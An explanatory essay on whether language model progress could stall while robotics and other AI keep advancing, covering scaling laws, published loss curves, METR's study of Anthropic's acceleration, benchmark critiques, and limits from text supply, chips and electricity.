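# Whether language model progress can plateau while robotics and other areas of AI keep advancing

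## What it would mean for language models to plateau

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT runs on such models. Robots, self-driving cars and weather forecasting programs also rely on neural networks, but they work with images, movements and physical measurements, and many contain no language model. Some people therefore think language models could stop improving while these other systems keep improving.

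That expectation combines two claims. The first is that a shortage of text, chips, money or ideas would stall language models. The second is that the same shortage would not stall robotics or scientific AI, which depends on what is in short supply. If chip factories could not keep up with demand, a robotics company that needs the same chips would be in trouble too, but if language model developers had run out of useful text, the robotics company might hardly be affected. Both claims are hypothetical for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the newest published figures as further evidence that progress is speeding up.

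### How developers build a language model

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a program cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network in stretches. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program then checks which token actually came next and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token more probable, repeating this over an enormous number of tokens. Nobody tells the network what a verb or a prime number is, but it learns a good deal more than spelling and grammar because other skills also help it predict text. For example, a network that can do a sum can more easily predict the last line of the worked solution.

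Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much good at answering questions. To make it useful, developers post-train it to imitate written examples of good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test, and training makes the steps behind successful attempts more likely. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, similarly describes pretraining as creating latent capabilities that prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning draw out, although newer methods blur the line between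 the stages. Progress in pretraining and post-training can speed up or slow down separately, so a claim that language models have stalled needs to specify the stage.

### Log-perplexity, worked out for one sentence

The natural score for pretraining is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or just loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Developers compute it on text held out of the training data.

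Suppose a model is predicting the sentence "The train was late", with one token per word and the first word given. It assigns a probability of 0.05 to "train", 0.40 to "was" and 0.25 to "late", each given the words before it. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.996, 0.916 and 1.386. They add up to 5.298, and their average over the three tokens, the log-perplexity, is 1.77. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 5.8, so the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among six equally likely words. A better model might give the same three words probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, for a log-perplexity of 1.30. A log-perplexity of zero would require predicting every word with certainty, which no reader could do either, since the train might just as well have been early or full.

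The score depends on how the text is cut up. If a different tokenizer (the program that does the cutting) split "train" into two pieces, and the second was almost certain once the first had appeared, the same total of 5.298 would be spread over four tokens. The average would drop to 1.32 with no improvement in prediction. Mowshowitz raises this worry about OpenAI's own series because the company switched tokenizers partway through. Log-perplexity in that series fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports two further reservations. Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score does not prove accuracy (a model can predict a popular misconception extremely well), and Microsoft's AI chief considers the scores of different laboratories not directly comparable.

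### The form of a scaling law

When developers plot loss against the computing power they spent on training, the points tend to lie on a smooth curve:

L = E + k·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used for training, usually counted in arithmetic operations. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power and data. The second term is the removable part of the loss. Its size at a given C depends on the constant k, which better algorithms can lower, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

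OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described power laws of this kind for text, without a floor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) added the floor and fitted the curve to images, video and mathematics problems as well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of this form to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power.

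The exponent α sets the fraction of the removable loss that each tenfold increase in C eliminates. That fraction stays the same while the removable loss shrinks, so returns diminish. Suppose the loss is 1.000, of which 0.60 is floor and 0.40 is removable, and α is 0.05. Ten times the computing power brings the loss to 0.957, the next tenfold increase to 0.918 and the one after that to 0.883. The reductions are 0.043, 0.039 and 0.035, and each requires ten times as much computing power as the one before. Early work on text found an exponent of about 0.05. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates that, with this exponent and no floor, halving the loss takes twenty doublings of computing power, a factor of about a million.

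How quickly returns diminish is less certain than that figure suggests, because the exponent depends on what one assumes about the floor, the loss that more computing power cannot remove. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews one set of published results in which a curve without a floor gives an exponent of about 0.067, while a curve with a floor fits much better and gives about 0.120. Halving the loss takes roughly 31,000 times the computing power if the smaller exponent is right. The larger exponent reduces that to about 320 times, but only for halving the part of the loss above the floor.

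Nobody knows what the floor for text is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that it depends only on the task's data, so no improvement to the model can change it. But Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of it for natural language in 2020, even from the largest models of the day, and OpenAI's 2026 post, as quoted in Mint's *Explained*, still lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. The origin of the curve is also unsettled. A popular suggestion, discussed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is that the power law comes from power laws already in the data, such as the one for word frequencies. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise observed behaviour without fully explaining its cause. Extrapolating from such a fit therefore relies on the assumption that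 whatever produces the curve will persist.

Language models have improved quickly from year to year despite small returns per unit of computing power, because C grew so quickly. By Forethought's count, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In the same essay, Forethought estimated that at the start of 2025 computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for the same performance by a factor of three a year, for a combined yearly gain of about twelvefold. Better algorithms of this kind lower k but don't change α, so returns still diminish at the same rate.

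### Four things that people call a plateau

A plateau is better understood as a lasting fall in the rate of improvement than as a flat line, because a power law never becomes flat. People apply the word to at least four different things: prediction loss, measured ability, value per dollar, and developers' willingness to continue.

Prediction loss could stop falling because computing power stopped growing or because models had come close to the lowest possible loss. A plateau would matter less if the last small reductions in loss brought large gains in ability. Henighan and colleagues found this pattern when they finetuned image-generating networks to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had nearly levelled off. Something similar is plausible for text. In a doctor's letter, the token that gives the dose is a tiny share of the text,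 but it has to be right. OpenAI, which has an interest in this being true, expects that progress on perplexity will appear to slow near the limit while smaller gains correspond to larger leaps in ability, but for language models this is still a forecast.

Measured ability can also rise while loss stays the same. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raises ability drastically but does not reduce perplexity, as OpenAI acknowledges in a passage that Mint quotes. Mowshowitz reads the company's figures as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, and that nearly all the progress between them came from post-training. Someone tracking only loss would have concluded that the models had plateaued while their abilities were still improving.

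Ability is harder to measure than loss, and the most common mistake is to read saturation as a plateau. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate good models from better ones. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) ran the same analysis on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and let the models make many attempts at each problem. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once approached 100%, and additional computing power helped less and less. On MATH, the models were still far from perfect, and at 10,000 attempts per problem the error fell considerably faster as computing power increased, with an exponent of about 0.58, compared with 0.38 on GSM8K. The GSM8K results alone would have looked like a plateau because the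 benchmark had few unsolved problems left. OpenAI says that the benchmarks of GPT-2's time were also largely saturated around GPT-4. But the abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that the company now calls transformative came later.

One remedy is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into a score that has no maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this. It puts GPT-5 Pro (released October 2025) at about 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro (released April 2026) at about 161. Such an index ranks models well enough, but whether ten points near the top represent as much ability as ten points lower down depends on its statistical model. A change in the index's slope is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the pace of progress than it looks.

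Value per dollar can change differently for developers and customers. Forethought judges that developers' progress per dollar spent on training is probably getting worse on most measures, although the financial return on a small gain in quality may be large enough to justify the expense. Customers can still get more for their money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they illustrate how a model can become better value without a large gain in ability. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, argued at the end of 2024 that the link between capability gains and economic impact is extremely weak, because product development and adoption are the bottlenecks. If they are right, investors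 could see revenue level off while the models kept improving.

Finally, developers may choose to stop. Pachocki's post proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that laboratories would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his example of such a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS, the proposal does not specify a first limit or a date. If developers stopped in this way, released models would stop improving, but that would not be evidence of a technical limit, and the developers could later resume. A robotics company outside the agreement might still be free to continue training, so this is one of the easier ways to imagine language models plateauing while other areas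 advance.

### Robot models, world models and coupling

A robot policy is the program, usually a trained network, that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands. Some policies are trained for a single task and don't process language. Others build on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. Engineers train such a model further until it outputs movements, and the result is called a vision-language-action model. A person can tell a robot with this kind of policy to put the cup in the sink, and one network processes the sentence and the camera images and controls the arm.

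A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. Given a picture of a cup at the edge of a table and a push to the left, it might generate video of the cup falling. A robot can use these predictions to compare possible actions before it moves, and developers can use the model as a simulator to train or test a policy.

Coupling is the degree to which progress in one area of AI depends on progress in another. The most direct form is sharing models, as when a vision-language-action model builds on what a vision-language model has learned. Areas can also share methods. Henighan and colleagues used essentially the same network design for text, images, video and mathematics, and found that performance improved smoothly with scale in each, with a different exponent for each kind of data. Companies developing language models and those developing other systems may also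 compete for the same chips, data centres, staff and investors. A shortage of chips would hold back everyone who needs them, whereas a language model company that cut back its training runs would free chips, engineers and capital for others.

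## Whether language model progress has slowed

### The reports of late 2024

In late 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were no longer bringing the gains developers expected. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected the reports that December. According to The Information, OpenAI's Orion, trained to succeed GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg wrote that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic was behind schedule with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation. The companies' releases were consistent with these reports. Anthropic had removed from its website a promise to release Opus in 2024, and Google had not released a new model of its largest size in more than a year. Both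 companies were instead releasing smaller models that roughly matched or beat their previous large ones.

Fast Company's *How OpenAI's Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* reports that some researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, agreed that making models bigger brought smaller gains than it once had. New training data had become scarce, and additional computing power had become very expensive.

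SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, disputed the reports. It said that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well, but that a model of that size is expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had therefore kept Opus in house and used it to write training data for Sonnet and to grade Sonnet's answers. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any larger secret model had helped to produce Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. Opus may still have trained well, but his denial leaves open why Anthropic had not released it.

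Such reports could mean that a model's loss ended up higher than the scaling law predicted, in which case the law had stopped holding. They could also mean that the loss fell as predicted but the model's abilities improved less than its developers had hoped. Outsiders could not tell which was true in 2024 because the companies kept their loss figures secret.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026, in the post by Jakub Pachocki that also proposed common limits on development. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which it keeps out of training. The figures therefore measure how well each base model predicts code. A model could improve at this without improving equally at predicting novels or medical notes.

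OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared several models released between GPT-4 and OpenAI's latest when he replied to Pachocki in December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports the values as 0.904 for both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, 0.902 for o1's successor, o3, and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. One of them, at about 0.76, began to resolve open mathematics problems that the company had been giving its models for over a year. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

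GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was about 2.5 for GPT-4 and about 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76.

Loss fell very unevenly. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released a year apart, and then hardly moved until late 2025. Mowshowitz says the renewed improvement began with GPT-5.3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series and estimated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before February 2026 and about 0.156 per year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

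The floor is unknown, but the recent drop in loss, from 0.90 to 0.76, is proportionally about twice as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 whether the floor is zero or 0.60. If the floor is zero, the recent drop removed about 16% of the loss and the earlier one removed 8%. If the floor is 0.60, the recent drop removed 47% of the loss that more training could remove, and the earlier one removed 21%.

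These figures allow a partial test of the 2024 reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in February 2025 that Orion was the internal name of GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 came nearly two years after GPT-4 and improved on it by about 0.034, to 0.876. That was less than half of the previous step, which supports The Information's account of a smaller jump. But scaling laws predict that reductions in loss will shrink, so the smaller step doesn't show that those laws had failed.

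GPT-4.5 also shows that at least part of OpenAI's flat stretch reflects which base models the company chose to build its products on. GPT-4.5 was at 0.876 in February 2025, but o3, released two months later, was back at 0.902, and on Mowshowitz's reading GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 at the end of the year. The most likely reason for this choice is cost, since a larger base model makes every answer more expensive and reasoning models write very long answers.

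### Whether the shape of the curve is real

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written on the economics of scaling, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. METR's second line covers only about nine months and a handful of models, so one unusual result could change its slope considerably.

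The most concrete worry is that OpenAI changed tokenizers, from cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k for GPT-4o, and the published values may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would appear to get worse, from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and the flat stretch would be partly due to the tokenizer change. Unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, this could not explain the drop in 2026, because GPT-4o and the models after it already used o200k.

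The choice of test text could have exaggerated the recent drop. If OpenAI put much more code into its training data in 2026, its models would become better at predicting code in particular, and the score would fall faster than on a broader sample of text.

Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check on OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve that goes back to the first Claude model of 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the loss of the November model as sharply lower. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, since each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. But a quirk of OpenAI's codebase or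 tokenizer would not lower the loss of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's curve therefore makes it more likely that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, though it cannot confirm the size of OpenAI's drop.

### What happened to ability during the flat stretch

METR's time horizon and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index both rose quickly while loss barely changed. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length to find the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 40-minute horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 minutes.

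The table's index values come from Epoch AI, and its rounded horizons come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. A dash means that neither source gives a figure for that model.

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon (50% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 0.99 | 118.6 | 30 seconds |
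| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.3 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.2 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 146.8 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | 152.0 | about 6 hours |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 14 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the time horizon grew about 90-fold with little change in loss. GPT-5 scored 24 points above the original GPT-4, although Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called it "uneventful" on its release in August 2025.

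Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores on Anthropic's own version of the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Post-training, which leaves the base model's loss unchanged, accounts for most of this progress. Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and to give them more computing power while they answered. OpenAI's o1, for example, could abandon a failing approach to a problem and try another. Tworek, who led the work on o1, told Fast Company that developers could scale several things.

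So one component of progress can stall for years while the whole continues to advance, though the timing of the stall matters. OpenAI says that GPT-4 was already good enough at step-by-step reasoning to motivate the company to train that skill directly. Post-training therefore built on earlier advances in pretraining, and it might not have made up for a stall at the level of GPT-2.

### Whether ability improved at a faster rate

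Scores rose during these years, so progress did not stop, but a plateau can also mean a lasting slowdown, which would show in the rate of improvement. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update of January 2026, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. This change raises the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to a factor of about ten.

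Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve only to models released before a cutoff date, checked how well the curve predicted the models of the following months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. This method penalises curves that fit the past closely but forecast badly.

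The test covered the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on all but WeirdML. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

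WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. But the result also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. The measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

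A second doubt is how long the faster pace can last. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that time horizons grew faster because developers were quickly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, until it approached the amount they used for pretraining. They could not keep increasing it that quickly once the two were about equal. If the extra growth ended there, it would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total. The steep fall in pretraining loss during 2026 weakens this doubt, because another source of improvement appeared as the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning may have been running out.

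The index and the time horizons are also less independent than they look. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that developers and testers choose benchmarks partly based on what current models can do. The same measurement quirk could therefore have produced the 2024 speed-up in both.

Estimates of the longest time horizons have become very imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Lee gives an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to locate the limit of its ability. For that reason, Lee thought in April 2026 that the latest apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In the autumn, METR obtained data from inside a developer, which could help settle the question.

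### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report, lists what Anthropic gave them: measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark results for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones, and interviews with the staff responsible.

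In its main measurement, METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing on the other evidence as well, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

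Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that the public could not use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

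The speed-up is harder to explain than to measure. METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve it by increasing training compute faster than before. This is consistent with a later statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said, according to 机器之心, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and that people tend to overestimate the figure.

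METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, other changes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI use added the rest. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told the evaluators that AI mostly helps human researchers and does not yet do much research on its own.

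Some of the evidence for AI's contribution is weak. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR rightly gave these answers very little weight. In an earlier METR experiment, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools dated from early 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it shows that people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

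METR's tests of AI working alone make it unlikely that autonomous AI research was already driving progress by the middle of 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that volunteers had already been optimising for about two years. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, whereas human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. This does not contradict the finding about Anthropic, where people direct the work and the models are newer.

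OpenAI explains its recent gains differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. In a footnote reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Both explanations could be right, since they concern different companies and different measures, but the 80% figure should not be applied to the whole industry.

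Outsiders can do little to check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its overall judgements. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

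There are some reasons to trust that judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also concluded that its host, Anthropic, had understated the acceleration in its public risk report of August. The result was also a surprise. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

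METR lists several ways it could have overestimated the change. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers can be verified, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

### Evidence that the benchmarks overstate progress

Critics of the benchmarks accept that scores are rising but doubt that they reflect progress on the work people care about. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about real jobs, because a program can score them, they involve no other people or systems, and mistakes seldom have consequences. He also objects that METR measured human completion times on a small and unrepresentative group.

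Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that success half the time is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter, but Witkin acknowledges that they have lengthened at a similar rate. The choice of bar therefore affects how capable the models look more than how quickly they seem to improve. Marcus also credits much of the recent gain to the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. If he is right, there is reason to doubt that bigger models alone produced the gain, though users benefit either way.

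Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has made the strongest case against a general acceleration. Marcus cites Naam's graph from spring 2026, which shows Claude Mythos near the existing trend on the Capabilities Index, even though its time horizon had caused alarm. In September 2026, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam compared benchmark trends with data on tasks from inside OpenAI and Google. On his reading, performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. Those tasks are closer than benchmarks are to the work AI would have to do better to speed up its own development. If scores on public tests rise while results on real work do not, developers may have become better at training models for the kinds of problems in those tests.

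Some of the METR study's findings partly counter Naam's argument. His graph showed a released model close to the trend, and METR found a clearer acceleration after adding models that Anthropic had not released. METR also reports signs that Anthropic's index has at times understated the growth of real-world effects, the opposite of what Naam's comparison would suggest. A flat score on research tasks may also hide progress. If a long task counts as solved only when every part is right, a model can complete more of the parts before its score rises.

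Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on how benchmarks are designed. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers were evidently finding more uses for the models. But growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. Revenue can also rise because customers adopt abilities that models already had, so faster revenue growth is not conclusive evidence that the models themselves are improving faster.

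The evidence against a slowdown is therefore strongest for programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check. There is little public evidence about open-ended work, and Naam's comparison is consistent with much slower progress there. Even on his reading, the flat results are for particular research tasks at one company, which is far from enough to show that language models as a whole have stopped improving.

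## What could bring language model progress to a stop

Language models have improved quickly while developers increased the inputs to training several-fold a year, but none of those inputs can grow at that rate indefinitely. Even a developer whose models are improving faster than ever could run short of text, chips, electricity or money. The gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could also run out.

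### The supply of text

A larger model needs more training text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still treats Chinchilla, a 2022 scaling law, as the basic account of how data and computing power determine loss. As a rule of thumb, Chinchilla calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter (one of the network's adjustable numbers), and training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By this rule, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, a common guess for GPT-4.5, would train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. Because model size and data grow together, a hundred times the computing power requires ten times the text.

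According to an estimate from late 2024, human-written text becomes a serious constraint for training runs of about 6 × 10^27 operations, and developers might stretch it to runs of about 5 × 10^28 at most. By the same rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, runs of those sizes would need roughly 140 trillion and 410 trillion tokens. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4.5's level, they would reach the first size around the end of 2026 and the second about a year later. They have not grown that fast. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations each, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, which is less than a sixtieth of the first size. But developers usually train small models that are inexpensive to run on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so good text could become scarce earlier than the rule implies. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum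 analysis of training budgets, assumes that pretraining will use up the reserve of natural text this decade.

The main substitute for human-written text is synthetic data, which models write themselves. Synthetic data works best when something outside the model can check it. For example, a model can write a million programs, run them and keep the ones that pass their tests. The test results add information the model did not have. An essay on the causes of a war has no comparable test, so a model trained on its own essays mostly reinforces what it already produces, including its errors.

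Researchers disagree about how much the need for data falls as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would ease the shortage every year. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web pages. If Millidge is right, running out of data would slow algorithmic progress too, and a developer can remove the junk from a data set only once. Data for post-training is easier to expand, because companies can pay experts to write it or have AI systems build new practice tasks.

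### Chips and electricity

OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By 2024, developers were training models such as GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s. *Slowdown After 2028* projected that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would hold 400,000 to 500,000 next-generation chips in 2026. That would be about 19 times as many chips as in 2022, each about eight times as fast, so total computing power would grow roughly 150-fold in four years.

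The number of chips in one place cannot keep growing like this, because a company can go from buying a small share of the world's output to buying a large one only once. The same analysis predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. New hardware is also slow to reach customers. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that companies will not finish most of their installations of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, a system announced for 2027, until 2029.

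Training runs can keep growing faster than the world's AI computing capacity for some time. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put the growth of that capacity at about 3.3-fold a year, and the growth of the computing power used in individual training runs at four- to fivefold. Training runs are therefore taking a growing share of the total, but the share started small. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. At those growth rates, the share would take about seven years to rise tenfold, although a company that cut its experiments to make room would probably find fewer improvements to its algorithms.

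Companies can also get more from each chip through better design, which makes the output of existing chip factories go further but doesn't add new factories. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes hardware designed for OpenAI's own workloads as one source of speed and efficiency, and announces the first measured results from a project called Jalapeño.

Electricity limits how many chips a company can run in one place. A campus planned for 2026 draws about one gigawatt. According to forum estimates from 2025, there were too few signs of five-gigawatt campuses to count on them by 2028, and 2029 to 2031 was more likely. Going from one gigawatt to five in three to five years means multiplying a campus's electricity supply by about 1.4 to 1.7 each year. Computing power could grow faster than that only with more efficient chips or training across several sites. Reinforcement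 learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because a model's attempts at different tasks don't depend on one another.

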